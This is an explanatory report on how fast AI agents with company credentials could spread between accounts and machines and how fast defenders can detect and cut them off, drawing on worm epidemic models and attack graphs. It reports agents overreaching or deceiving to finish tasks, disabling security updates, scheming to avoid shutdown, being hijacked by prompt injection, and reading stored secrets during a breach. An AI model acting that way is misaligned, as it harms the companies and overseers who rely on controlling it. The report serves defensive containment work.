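# Rogue AI agents inside a company: how fast they can spread and how fast they can be contained

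## What an internal AI agent can reach and which times are compared

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands and use services over many steps. Companies now run agents on their own computers, with passwords and permissions, to write software, run experiments and look after other systems. Sometimes an agent does something its operators did not want. The harm depends partly on how fast the agent gets into other accounts and machines, if it does, compared with how fast people or software notice it and shut it out.

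The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In May, the US agency CISA (2026) released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries. It describes an agent as a model combined with external tools, data sources, a memory and some way of planning. A person sets a goal, often a loose one such as the guidance's example, "minimise downtime for this server", and the agent works out the steps. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of the job, so one misbehaving process may turn into several.

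### Why companies grant the access

Companies give coding agents a shell, a text interface for sending commands to an operating system, so that the agents can run code and test whether their fixes work. Agents that build software also have to install ready-made packages written by other people, because modern software relies heavily on such packages. Downloading them from the open internet is risky, so some companies keep copies on their own package server.

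OpenAI explained its setup in a technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents it was testing broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research environment was meant to give an agent a usable computer, with a shell, the programming language Python, a browser and package installation. The internal package server was meant to reduce direct contact with outside systems and make the environment more reliable. This arrangement is sensible, but it also puts one server within reach of many agents.

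Agents need access to code repositories, where a company keeps its source code, and cloud accounts, through which it rents computing power, for similar reasons. An agent has to read code to change it and start machines to run an experiment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) sorted such permissions into access (reading information and using resources such as computing power), write (producing new code or tools) and execute (putting these into effect, for instance by merging code with no human in between). They were mostly guessing, because at the time no public evidence showed what internal systems could reach.

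Anthropic now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*. A year earlier, it would have rejected the idea outright. Anthropic says the access has made its developers more productive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's own reporting that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026.

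Once agents do most of a process, the steps that still need a person determine how fast it runs, which puts pressure on companies to give agents more access. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time idle, waiting for human input. Requests for approval add to this waiting, and companies can avoid them by giving agents standing permission.

### How internal use differs from a public product

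*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The definition excludes development, when a tool is not yet operational. This report uses the term more broadly, to cover use inside any organisation that builds or runs the system. It also includes training and testing, because some of the best-documented incidents began in test runs.

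Customers of a public product use the model through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions. An internal research agent might well be able to run code on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do. Kwon and Casper add that staff may be free to rewrite the agent's standing instructions, or to connect it to other agents that call on one another with little human oversight.

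AI models used inside a company often have weaker safeguards than public ones. The users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, so the company may accept risks it would not accept in public. A model that refuses requests can also hinder research, so companies sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often run without the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) that protect its public products.

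An agent with fewer safeguards can still have some. Anthropic said that in a set of incidents in its own security tests, the models had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring but had kept their safety training. It also said the tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. Model filters and machine isolation are separate safeguards, so a company can drop either one and keep the other.

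### Credentials and reach

A credential is a password, key or token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) that proves to a service who is making a request and what they may do. An account that belongs to a program rather than a person is called a service account. Sharing one service account among many programs is convenient. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared the same credential for the package server by design.

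The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against using keys that stay the same for a long time or that several agents share, because intruders can steal them more easily. Sharing also makes the defenders' work harder. The server's log may record which account acted but not which agent used it, and cancelling a shared key stops every well-behaved workload that relies on it along with the bad one.

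Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in one program and gives it a token for that program's repository. The token also gives access to the build server, the machine that turns source code into finished software, so that the agent can check that its fixes compile. The build server fetches code from other repositories, uploads finished software to the company's cloud account and publishes packages, and it stores a token for each of these jobs.

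If the agent can read that store, it gains the build server's permissions in addition to its own. Some of the new tokens may give it access to machines that store more tokens. The agent can reach the cloud account in two steps using valid credentials, even though nobody decided that a bug-fixing agent should have that access.

*Lateral movement* is the security term for going from one machine, account or service to another after entering the first. An agent's *reach* is everything it can access with the credentials it holds or can obtain, which may be far more than the permissions somebody approved. Anthropic uses "blast radius" to mean the most damage a failure could theoretically do. The company says this only grows as capabilities and access expand, even while better training and safeguards make a failure less likely.

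The build server example is invented but plausible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI itself, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

An agent's reach also includes other agents. In one scenario from the six agencies, a company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without checking the component's privileges. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent's access to customer accounts, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another of the agencies' scenarios, the attacker does everything under a trusted agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate and people take longer to notice.

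### Rogue deployments, and how an agent comes to misbehave

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines a *rogue deployment* as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust.

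Because the definition says "or", agents that staff have discovered but not yet stopped still count, since they have no permission to run. On a strict reading, a run that staff started on purpose does not count, even if the agent is reading files it should leave alone, because staff know it is running and have allowed it to, and are wrong only about what it is doing. An agent can therefore misbehave quite seriously before it counts as a rogue deployment, while the time available to stop it is already running out.

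An agent may simply be pursuing its task by forbidden means. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses a related term, overreach, for an agent knowingly going beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or used deception to finish them, or to appear to have finished them.

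In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read and mistake for an instruction. For example, an attacker might send a phishing email to a company whose agent monitors the inbox, causing the agent to download malware. The attacker then has something close to a corrupt employee, who has legitimate access and appears to be working normally.

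An agent might also work against its operators to pursue its own goals. Stix and colleagues define scheming systems as ones that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend. Such an agent might, for example, misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. This kind of behavior has the least real-world evidence. In its report on March to June 2026, METR wrote that it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. However, scheming is hard to separate from ordinary overreach, because an agent that cheats on a task and hides the cheating also deceives its operators, though for a smaller gain.

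The same times can be compared in all three cases because, whatever the reason for the behaviour, somebody or something has to notice it, decide to stop the agent and then stop it. How long each step takes may differ. A scheming agent would presumably choose actions that are hard to notice to delay discovery, and a human hijacker can try another way in when a token stops working. Responders may not know at first which kind of case they have, but they can cut off access without knowing.

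### The timeline

Five events mark the course of an incident: the first unwanted action, the alert, the decision to stop the agent, the cut-off and the end of the clean-up. Security teams already use a similar order. The standard lifecycle of the US standards agency NIST (2026) runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment and eradication. The main difference is that the decision is a separate event here, because an alert does not stop the agent unless someone acts on it.

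| Interval | Starts with | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | the first unwanted action | the first alert about it goes off |
| Decision time | the alert | someone, or some program, decides to stop the agent |
| Cut-off time | the decision | the agent can no longer act |
| Clean-up time | the cut-off | staff have removed what the agent left behind and replaced the credentials it saw |

The start of an incident is the hardest time to determine. Investigators usually identify the first unwanted action in hindsight, and they can disagree about what counts as one. OpenAI's chronology of the July incident, for example, begins in April, when an agent wrote a file to the package server. Choosing an earlier start makes a company look slower to detect the incident.

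Cut-off here means the time at which the original agent, any agents it has started, and any later agent that can find a token it stored can no longer act. Ending the original agent's process is not enough if any of the others can still act.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar measure that adds three lags. These run from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI killed the run 2.5 hours after that. Detection time was therefore at most 15 minutes. The remaining two and a half hours or so include both decision time and cut-off time, which the published figures do not separate. The reviewer may have spent most of that period deciding, or may have decided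 at once and then struggled to kill the run.

Those two possibilities call for different remedies, and a better monitor would help with neither. Even an instant alert would have shortened the incident by less than 10%.

The agent can keep acting during the first three intervals, so the time it has to spread is the sum of detection time, decision time and cut-off time. Clean-up can take much longer, but by then the agent has stopped spreading. Whether the total is too long depends on how fast the agent works. Three hours may be harmless if it needs a day to find its second credential, but far too long if it needs a minute. The central question is therefore how many accounts, machines and services the agent, together with any agents it starts, can get into before cut-off.

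## Epidemic models and the reaction time needed to stop computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human help. Large outbreaks in the early 2000s prompted researchers to calculate how fast defenders would have to react to stop a worm, using mathematics from the study of infectious disease.

Worms are much simpler than AI agents. Every copy does the same thing, and the two main examples here, Code Red and Slammer, picked their targets at random. This makes them easy to model, and the models give exact conditions for an outbreak to grow or die out.

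Code Red infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. Each copy tried random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable server it found. A programming error made every copy of the first version try the same addresses, so it spread slowly and reached few machines (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002, *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*). A corrected version appeared on July 19, 2001 and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours.

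### Growth with no response

Suppose every vulnerable machine is either infected or susceptible, meaning it could still catch the worm. Let *i* be the infected share of these machines, so 1 − *i* is the susceptible share. Let β (beta) be the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per hour.

Early in the outbreak, almost every machine it reaches is still susceptible, so it causes about β new infections an hour. Once half the machines carry the worm, half of its contacts achieve nothing and it causes only β/2. In general it causes β(1 − *i*). Multiplying this by the infected share gives the rate at which that share grows:

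di/dt = βi(1 − i)

This is the logistic equation. Its solution is

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has reached half of the machines. The curve is S-shaped. It rises exponentially at first, is steepest at T, and then flattens as the worm runs out of new machines.

During the exponential phase, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e^(βt) in time t. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time, ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β.

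Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the hourly number of probes reaching one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found a rate of about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 23 minutes (0.69/1.8 hours) early in the outbreak. A delay of one hour multiplies the number by e^1.8, or about six, a delay of two hours by about 37, and a delay of three hours by about 220. The one-hour factor is larger than 2.8 (the original machine plus 1.8 new ones) because the new machines start infecting others before the hour is over.

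If the outbreak began with one infected machine among 360,000, the formula gives about four and a half hours for the worm to infect 1% of the machines and only another two and a half to infect 50%. So most of the time available to defenders passes while the worm is still rare and hard to notice.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, the contact rate depends on how fast it probes and how common vulnerable machines are:

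β = rN/2^32

Here r is the number of probes per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible internet addresses under the system then in use. Six probes per second and 360,000 vulnerable machines give a rate of 1.8 per hour, the same as the fitted rate.

Code Red shut itself off at midnight UTC and started again on August 1. This time the fitted growth rate was only 0.7 per hour, so infections doubled about every hour. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as before, presumably because owners had fixed the rest. Fixing machines therefore slows a worm that scans at random, as well as reducing the number of machines it can infect.

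The simple logistic model fits the start of the July outbreak better than its end. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) pointed out that the number of probes fell during the last five hours before the shut-off, which a logistic curve cannot reproduce. They attributed the drop to people cleaning, fixing and disconnecting machines, and to the worm's own traffic overloading some routers. Their model with both effects put the infected share at roughly 60% at 19:00 UTC, a time when Staniford and colleagues had thought the worm was close to running out of targets. The simple model is therefore a poor guide to total damage, but it works for the early phase, when defenders still have a chance of stopping the worm.

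The model also lets any machine infect any other with equal ease. That was roughly true of web servers on the open internet, but it is less true inside a company, where an agent's reach depends on the credentials it can get.

### Removal and the reproduction number

The logistic model has no defenders. The SIR model adds them through a third state: machines are susceptible, infected or removed. A removed machine no longer spreads the worm and cannot catch it again, because somebody has cleaned, isolated or shut it down. The removal rate γ (gamma) is the rate at which infected machines enter that state. With *s*, *i* and *r* for the three shares, the equations are

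ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Since di/dt = i(βs − γ), the infected share grows only while βs is larger than γ. At the start nearly every machine is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1, and the outbreak grows if β is larger than γ and shrinks if it is smaller.

There is a more intuitive way to put this. If defenders remove infected machines at a rate of two per hour for each infected machine, a machine spreads the worm for half an hour on average. In general the average is 1/γ. During that time the machine infects β others per hour, so over its whole infectious life it infects

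R0 = β/γ

The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everyone else is still susceptible. When R0 is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. R0 is below 1 exactly when the mean time to removal, 1/γ, is shorter than the mean time between onward infections, 1/β.

At Code Red's fitted rate, an infected machine caused a new infection every 33 minutes or so. Putting 1.8 per hour into the SIR equations gives these results for the early phase:

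| Mean time to removal | R0 | Number of infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | unlimited | doubles every 23 minutes |
| 2 hours | 3.6 | doubles every 32 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.8 | doubles every 52 minutes |
| 33 minutes | 1.0 | stays level |
| 20 minutes | 0.6 | halves every 35 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.3 | halves every 10 minutes |

Cutting the response time from two hours to one is a big improvement for the response team, but the worm still spreads, whereas a further cut to 20 minutes ends the outbreak.

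The threshold applies to the mean removal time, which a few slow removals can push too high. If defenders remove half of the infected machines in ten minutes and the rest in two hours, the mean is 65 minutes and R0 is about 1.95, so the worm still spreads.

An outbreak with R0 above 1 eventually runs short of targets. If infected machines are removed after an hour on average, R0 is 1.8, and the infected share stops growing once the susceptible share falls to 1/1.8, or 56%. By then 44% of the machines have caught the worm, and more will catch it while the outbreak declines.

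Zou and colleagues objected that the SIR model doesn't account for people fixing machines that are still susceptible, as they do in real outbreaks. These fixes lower β over time, so the table is somewhat pessimistic for long outbreaks. They make little difference in the first hour or two, when few people know about the worm.

### Slammer: doubling in seconds

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

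They put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, longer than the 23 minutes implied by the fitted rate of 1.8 per hour. Even by the shorter figure, Slammer doubled about 160 times faster. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. A copy of Slammer fitted into one small packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Each infected machine averaged about 4,000 probes per second in the early phase.

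The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a one-minute delay multiplied it by about 130. Each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds on average (8.5/0.69). By the SIR condition, defenders would have had to remove infected machines within 12 seconds on average to stop the spread.

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. Conditions for filtering were close to ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else depended on. Yet the filters did not limit the spread, because even the earliest came long after the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The same team concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

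Slammer's traffic knocked out cash machines and delayed flights, so it was obvious that something was wrong. The team pointed out that a similar worm could have stopped probing after ten minutes and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Defenders would then probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

### How fast is fast enough?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) tried to find the minimum requirements for any worm containment system, whatever technology it uses. They describe such systems by three properties: reaction time, containment strategy and extent of deployment.

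Reaction time is the time from the start of an infection until the defence is working. It includes noticing the infection, informing everyone who takes part in the defence and switching on the block, so it covers detection time, decision time and cut-off time.

The containment strategy determines what defenders block. With address blacklisting, they block all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, and must add each newly infected machine to the list. With content filtering, they block any traffic that contains the worm's signature, a single pattern that identifies the code of every copy.

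Deployment refers to which networks take part. Moore and colleagues began with the best case, in which every machine takes part and all are notified of an infection at the same moment.

The researchers simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2^32 addresses. Each infected machine sent ten probes per second, and any probe that hit a susceptible machine infected it at once. They ran each scenario at least 100 times and counted infections after 24 hours, their estimate of the least time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure. In the real Code Red outbreak, most owners took sixteen days to fix their machines.

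A worm that finds a few victims early by chance gets far ahead of the average. In one set of runs with no defence, the worm had reached 55% of the machines on average after four hours, and no more than 80% in 95 out of 100 runs. A defence that is adequate only for the average worm would therefore often fail. Moore and colleagues used the 95% level throughout, and counted a worm as fully contained if it reached no more than 1% of vulnerable machines in 95 out of 100 runs.

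Blacklisting contained the simulated Code Red if the reaction time was below 20 minutes. Content filtering could take up to two hours.

The 20-minute reaction time agrees with the SIR threshold. Ten probes per second give a contact rate of about 3 per hour (the rate fitted to the real worm was 1.8), so an infected machine infects another about every 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, but if they take longer, the worm spreads faster than they can blacklist infected machines. With a reaction time of two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day despite blacklisting.

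Content filtering allows more time than blacklisting because defenders only have to react once. The worm spreads freely until the filter comes on, and then it stops everywhere. At 3 new infections per hour, a single infected machine leads to about 420 after two hours, still only 0.1% of the total. With blacklisting, defenders have to react to each newly infected machine separately and block it before it infects others.

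The same choice exists with AI agents. Cancelling tokens one agent at a time resembles blacklisting, while shutting down a service they all depend on resembles content filtering. Shared credentials have drawbacks, but they help here because cancelling one cuts off every agent that uses it.

Content filtering loses its advantage over blacklisting if the worm changes its code with every copy, because defenders then need a new signature for each infected machine. An agent that can try a different approach when one stops working may cause the same problem.

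Faster worms leave less time:

| Probes per second | Blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code Red) | under 20 minutes, to hold it to 1% | under 2 hours, to hold it to 1% |
| 100 | 3 minutes, to hold it to 10% | 18 minutes, to hold it to 10% |
| 1,000 | no figure given | 2 minutes, to contain it |

Elsewhere in the paper, Moore and colleagues give the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1%. The difference is small in practice, because a worm that fast takes only about five minutes to go from 1% to 10%.

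All of these times assume that every machine takes part in containment. To test partial participation, Moore and colleagues mapped the internet using a routing table recorded on the day of the Code Red outbreak, and placed about 339,000 vulnerable machines in the networks where Code Red had found them. They then simulated content filtering in only some of the networks, with a reaction time of two hours.

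Code Red still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks had filters at their edges. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry traffic between other networks.

Even with that approach and a reaction time of less than a second, a worm that sent 100 probes per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines. Filters at the top 100 providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but the worm could still spread through the remaining 0.3%. Beyond some point, therefore, a faster reaction achieves nothing and only wider coverage helps. A company may be in a similar position if it can cancel an agent's access almost everywhere in a second but has forgotten one service.

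### Acting on suspicion

No signature exists yet for a new worm, so defenders have to rely on anomaly detectors, which are programs that flag unusual behaviour. These detectors also flag healthy machines. If a flagged machine stays blocked until a person has checked it, many healthy machines will be offline for a long time, so administrators are reluctant to automate such blocks.

Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003) suggested a compromise in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*. Their system blocks a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releases it after a short fixed time, whether or not anyone has checked it. The system blocks the machine again if the suspicious behavior returns. They borrowed this principle, "assume guilty before proven innocent", from disease control, where health authorities had quarantined people whose symptoms only slightly resembled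 those of SARS.

Suppose the detector needs five seconds on average to flag an infected machine, and each quarantine lasts ten seconds. The machine then alternates between about five seconds of freedom and ten seconds of quarantine, and spends two thirds of its time unable to infect anyone. In general, if the detector flags infected machines at rate λ and quarantine lasts for a time T, the quarantined share is

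λT/(1 + λT)

The worm spreads as if its contact rate were a third of the original. Zou and colleagues assumed that the detector would wrongly flag each healthy machine twice a day, which would take it offline for a total of only 20 seconds.

They tested these numbers on a simulated worm similar to Slammer, with 75,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 probes per second. They calculated that quarantine lengthens the doubling time from about 10 seconds to about 30. In the simulation, the worm still infected every machine because each quarantined machine went back online after ten seconds, but it took much longer than without quarantine.

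Quarantine can stop a worm when combined with permanent removal. Without quarantine, defenders would have to clean infected machines within about 14 seconds on average to bring R0 below 1. According to the formulas, quarantine extends that limit to about 37 seconds. Both limits are too short for people to meet, but the same proportional increase could make the deadline realistic for a slower worm. At Code Red's rate of 1.8 per hour, for example, quarantine that blocked infected machines for two thirds of the time would raise the limit from 33 minutes to around 100.

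Short quarantines also let defenders use a more sensitive detector, since each false alarm does less harm. A more sensitive detector catches more infected machines and catches them sooner. A company could likewise pause an agent for a few minutes on weak evidence, if the pause does not interrupt anything urgent.

The formulas rely on averages over many machines, and Zou and colleagues found them inaccurate at the most important time, the start of an outbreak, when few machines carry the worm. They also assume that the detector flags a released machine as readily as before. A program that behaved well for a while after its release would break that assumption.

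### Counting attempts instead of minutes

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models the early phase of a worm's spread as a branching process, which tracks infections one generation at a time and treats the number of new infections each machine causes as random. The machines infected at the outset are generation zero, and the machines they infect are generation one.

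Suppose that each infected machine can try at most M addresses before somebody takes it offline. Let p be the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines, so that each attempt succeeds with probability p. An infected machine then causes Mp new infections on average. A standard theorem about branching processes says that the outbreak is certain to die out if and only if this average is no more than 1. The condition is therefore

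M ≤ 1/p

For Code Red, p is 360,000 divided by 2^32, or about 0.000084. One address in 11,930 was vulnerable, so limiting each machine to 11,930 attempts would have stopped the worm. Slammer had fewer potential victims, an estimated 120,000, so its limit is 35,791.

The condition does not depend on the worm's speed. A fast worm uses up its attempts in minutes and a slow one in weeks, but both infect the same number of machines. At six probes per second, Code Red would make 11,930 attempts in 33 minutes, the same as the SIR deadline. Counting attempts is practical because nobody needs to notice the worm or know how fast it is.

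A limit just below 1/p guarantees that the outbreak ends, but the outbreak may grow fairly large first. If I₀ machines carry the worm at the start, the expected total number of infected machines is I₀/(1 − Mp). With ten infected machines at the start and a limit of 10,000 attempts, Mp is about 0.84 and the expected total is about 60. The total can vary a lot by chance, so Sellke and colleagues calculated its distribution. With 95% probability, Code Red would infect no more than 150 machines at a limit of 10,000 attempts, 50 at 7,500 and 27 at 5,000. A thousand simulated outbreaks at the limit of 10,000 closely matched the calculation.

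To avoid getting in the way of normal work, the proposed limit would count only different addresses, over a period of perhaps a month. A machine that reached the limit would go offline for a thorough check, and staff would check all the others before resetting the counters. In 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses. The busiest contacted about 4,000, so a limit of 5,000 would not have stopped any of them.

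The limit is generous only because a worm that guesses addresses at random misses most of the time. Staniford and colleagues describe Code Red II, a worm that appeared in August 2001 and chose seven out of eight of its targets from address ranges near its own. Vulnerable machines tend to have addresses close together, so the worm found them more often, and it spread rapidly inside an organisation's network once one copy had got past the firewall.

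An agent that finds a stored credential may also learn which service accepts it, and then it hardly has to guess. 1/p is ten if one attempt in ten succeeds, and two if every second attempt does. Ordinary work involves far more contacts than that, so counting contacts would no longer separate normal behaviour from spreading.

### Spread before the first symptom

Health authorities can isolate only the people they know to be ill, and some diseases spread before symptoms appear. The worm models mostly leave out this problem. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out how much it matters, using R0 and θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

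Suppose that authorities isolate everyone perfectly at the first symptom. Isolation then prevents all later transmission, but each case has already infected θR0 others on average. The outbreak dies out only if this number is below 1, which gives the condition

θ < 1/R0

Control becomes harder if isolation prevents only a fraction ε of the transmission after symptoms. Each case then infects R0(1 − ε(1 − θ)) others, where θ is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms.

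SARS met the condition easily. Fraser and colleagues put its R0 at 2 to 4 for the Hong Kong outbreak and θ below 11%, because patients became most infectious several days after falling ill. Even at an R0 of 4, the condition allows θ to be as high as 25%. With an R0 of 3 and θ at 11%, isolation had to prevent only about three quarters of the transmission after symptoms.

Pandemic influenza is much harder to contain. An estimated 30% to 50% of its transmission happens before symptoms appear, so isolation alone could work only if R0 were below about 2 to 3.

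COVID-19 did not meet the condition. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, estimated an R0 of 2.0 from the early epidemic in China. They put θ at 62%, including infections from contaminated surroundings, which was above the limit of 50%. Even with perfect isolation at the first symptom, each case would still have infected about 1.2 others. The estimate of θ is uncertain, and the lower end of its range is at the limit.

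For a worm or an agent, the first alert corresponds to the first symptom. If each machine infected with Code Red infected 1.8 others per hour and went unnoticed for an hour, it would infect 1.8 others before the alert. A response ten minutes after the alert would give a reproduction number of 2.1. An instant response would lower it to 1.8, and the worm would still spread. If the alert came after 25 minutes and the response took another five, the reproduction number would be 0.9 and the outbreak would die out.

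A worm that spreads unnoticed at first also leaves defenders with more machines to clean up. If nobody noticed Code Red for the first five hours, the logistic formula gives about 8,000 infected machines at the first alert. Defenders might be able to remove one machine in a minute, but they could not remove 8,000 that quickly.

A slow-spreading program can be as hard to contain as a fast one if it stays hidden long enough. A program that reaches a new machine every ten days and goes unnoticed on each machine for thirty has a reproduction number of 3. That is higher than Code Red's would be if defenders took an hour and a half to remove each infected machine. In 2002, Staniford and colleagues warned of "surreptitious" worms that hide in normal traffic, and estimated that one could take over more than 10 million machines without ever spreading fast.

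Defenders can make up for late symptoms by tracing contacts. When Fraser and colleagues added tracing to their model, authorities who isolated a patient also quarantined the people that patient had already infected, before those people fell ill. The equivalent for an agent is to check every account and machine it has touched, without waiting for each to raise an alert. But tracing has to start from a known case. When authorities in the simulations failed to isolate some patients, nobody traced those patients' contacts, and tracing worked less well than the equations predicted, sometimes much less well.

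## Models of an intruder moving from credential to credential

The number of infected machines is a poor measure of the danger from an intruder with a particular goal, although it suits worms, which do more damage the more machines they infect. Someone who wants a company's customer records may only have to take over a laptop, then an administrator's account, then the database, and can ignore every other machine on the network. If the intruder takes over four machines one after another and then stops, those four machines have caused three onward infections, an average of less than one each. By the standard of epidemic models, an R0 below 1 means the outbreak is under control, even if the intruder has already reached the records.

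Some harm also remains after the intruder has gone, because staff can clean machines and replace passwords but cannot take back data copied out of the company. SpecterOps (2025), a security company, describes an attack by a group called Storm-0501, which moved through the victim's network by repeatedly stealing credentials, until it had the highest administrator rights. It copied out sensitive data, then got into the victim's cloud systems and turned to ransomware. Cutting the group off just after the copying would have prevented the ransomware but not the theft.

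Defenders need to know how many steps an intruder like this needs to get from its starting point to critical systems, and how long those steps take.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a network whose nodes are machines, accounts and services. An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can also control the second. An arrow from an account to a machine may represent administrator rights, and an arrow from a machine to an account may represent a credential stored on that machine. An intruder who controls one node can reach every node that a chain of arrows connects it to.

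For the bug-fixing agent described earlier, one arrow leads from the agent to the build server and another from the build server to the cloud account.

The shortest path to a target is the one with the fewest steps. If defenders label each arrow with an estimate of how long that step takes, they can look for the quickest path instead. It may have more steps, since five easy steps can take less time than two hard ones. Each arrow corresponds to a permission, a stored credential or a habit, so defenders can also use the graph to see which changes would lengthen or break the path.

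### One login exposes the next

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, mapped a real organisation in this way to study what they call identity snowball attacks. When a person logs in to a computer, the computer keeps a digital ticket so that the person does not have to type a password for every service. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket to gain that person's rights on other machines. Those machines hold tickets from other people who have logged in, so the intruder can repeat the process.

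The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 security groups (lists of accounts that share permissions) and about 4.5 million arrows. Most accounts had administrator rights on only a few machines, but a small number had them on a great many.

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those used during the period and worked out how many others an intruder could take over from each. For 981 of them, the number was more than 1,000. The organisation kept the exact numbers above 1,000 confidential.

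This calculation ignores time and assumes that every login will happen again, so a patient intruder eventually gets every ticket. To see how fast an attack could go, the researchers instead assumed that each ticket disappears immediately after the login and that no login recurs outside the period. From a typical starting machine (the median of 100), the intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

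In that second calculation, the pace depends on how often staff log in, because the intruder has to wait for the next person to do so. A faster intruder would wait just as long. If credentials stay on a machine and remain valid, the intruder doesn't have to wait, and its own speed matters.

Heat-ray is software that finds small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into pieces. It proposes these removals to an administrator, who rejects the ones that would stop people from doing their jobs, and it learns from the answers. The first round produced 78 acceptable changes. Nine took administrator rights away from overly large groups, some with thousands of members, and 69 altered automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account. Of 1,000 starting points, the number from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 machines fell from 981 to 453 after these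 changes, and to 41 after ten rounds, which took less than three hours in all.

Simple rules did much worse. Removing administrator rights from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 dangerous starting points, and limiting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776. Applying both rules left 240. A permission that looks minor can be the only link between two large parts of a network, and checking one account or group at a time won't reveal that.

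Most of the inputs are records of logins and permissions, so this model relies less on guesswork than the others below. However, the results are calculations on a map of one organisation, and nobody tested them by attacking it. An intruder might not be able to follow some of the arrows on the map, for instance because a firewall blocks the connection. The researchers could not easily study more organisations, because the data would show an attacker how to break in.

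Security companies now sell analysis of how an intruder could move from credential to credential. In a report on how customers use it, SpecterOps (2025) found that their main aim is almost always to restrict access to the most powerful accounts. That helps against an intruder with one valuable target. It may do less to prevent the loss of thousands of ordinary machines, which is the danger that Dunagan and colleagues measured.

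### Protection time, detection time and reaction time

A graph shows where an intruder can go, but not whether defenders have time to react. The security writer Winn Schwartau put the condition into a simple rule, which forms the core of an approach called time-based security:

P > D + R

P is how long a protective measure delays an intruder, D is how long detection takes, and R is how long the reaction takes. For an AI agent, R is the time taken to decide on a response plus the time taken to cut the agent off.

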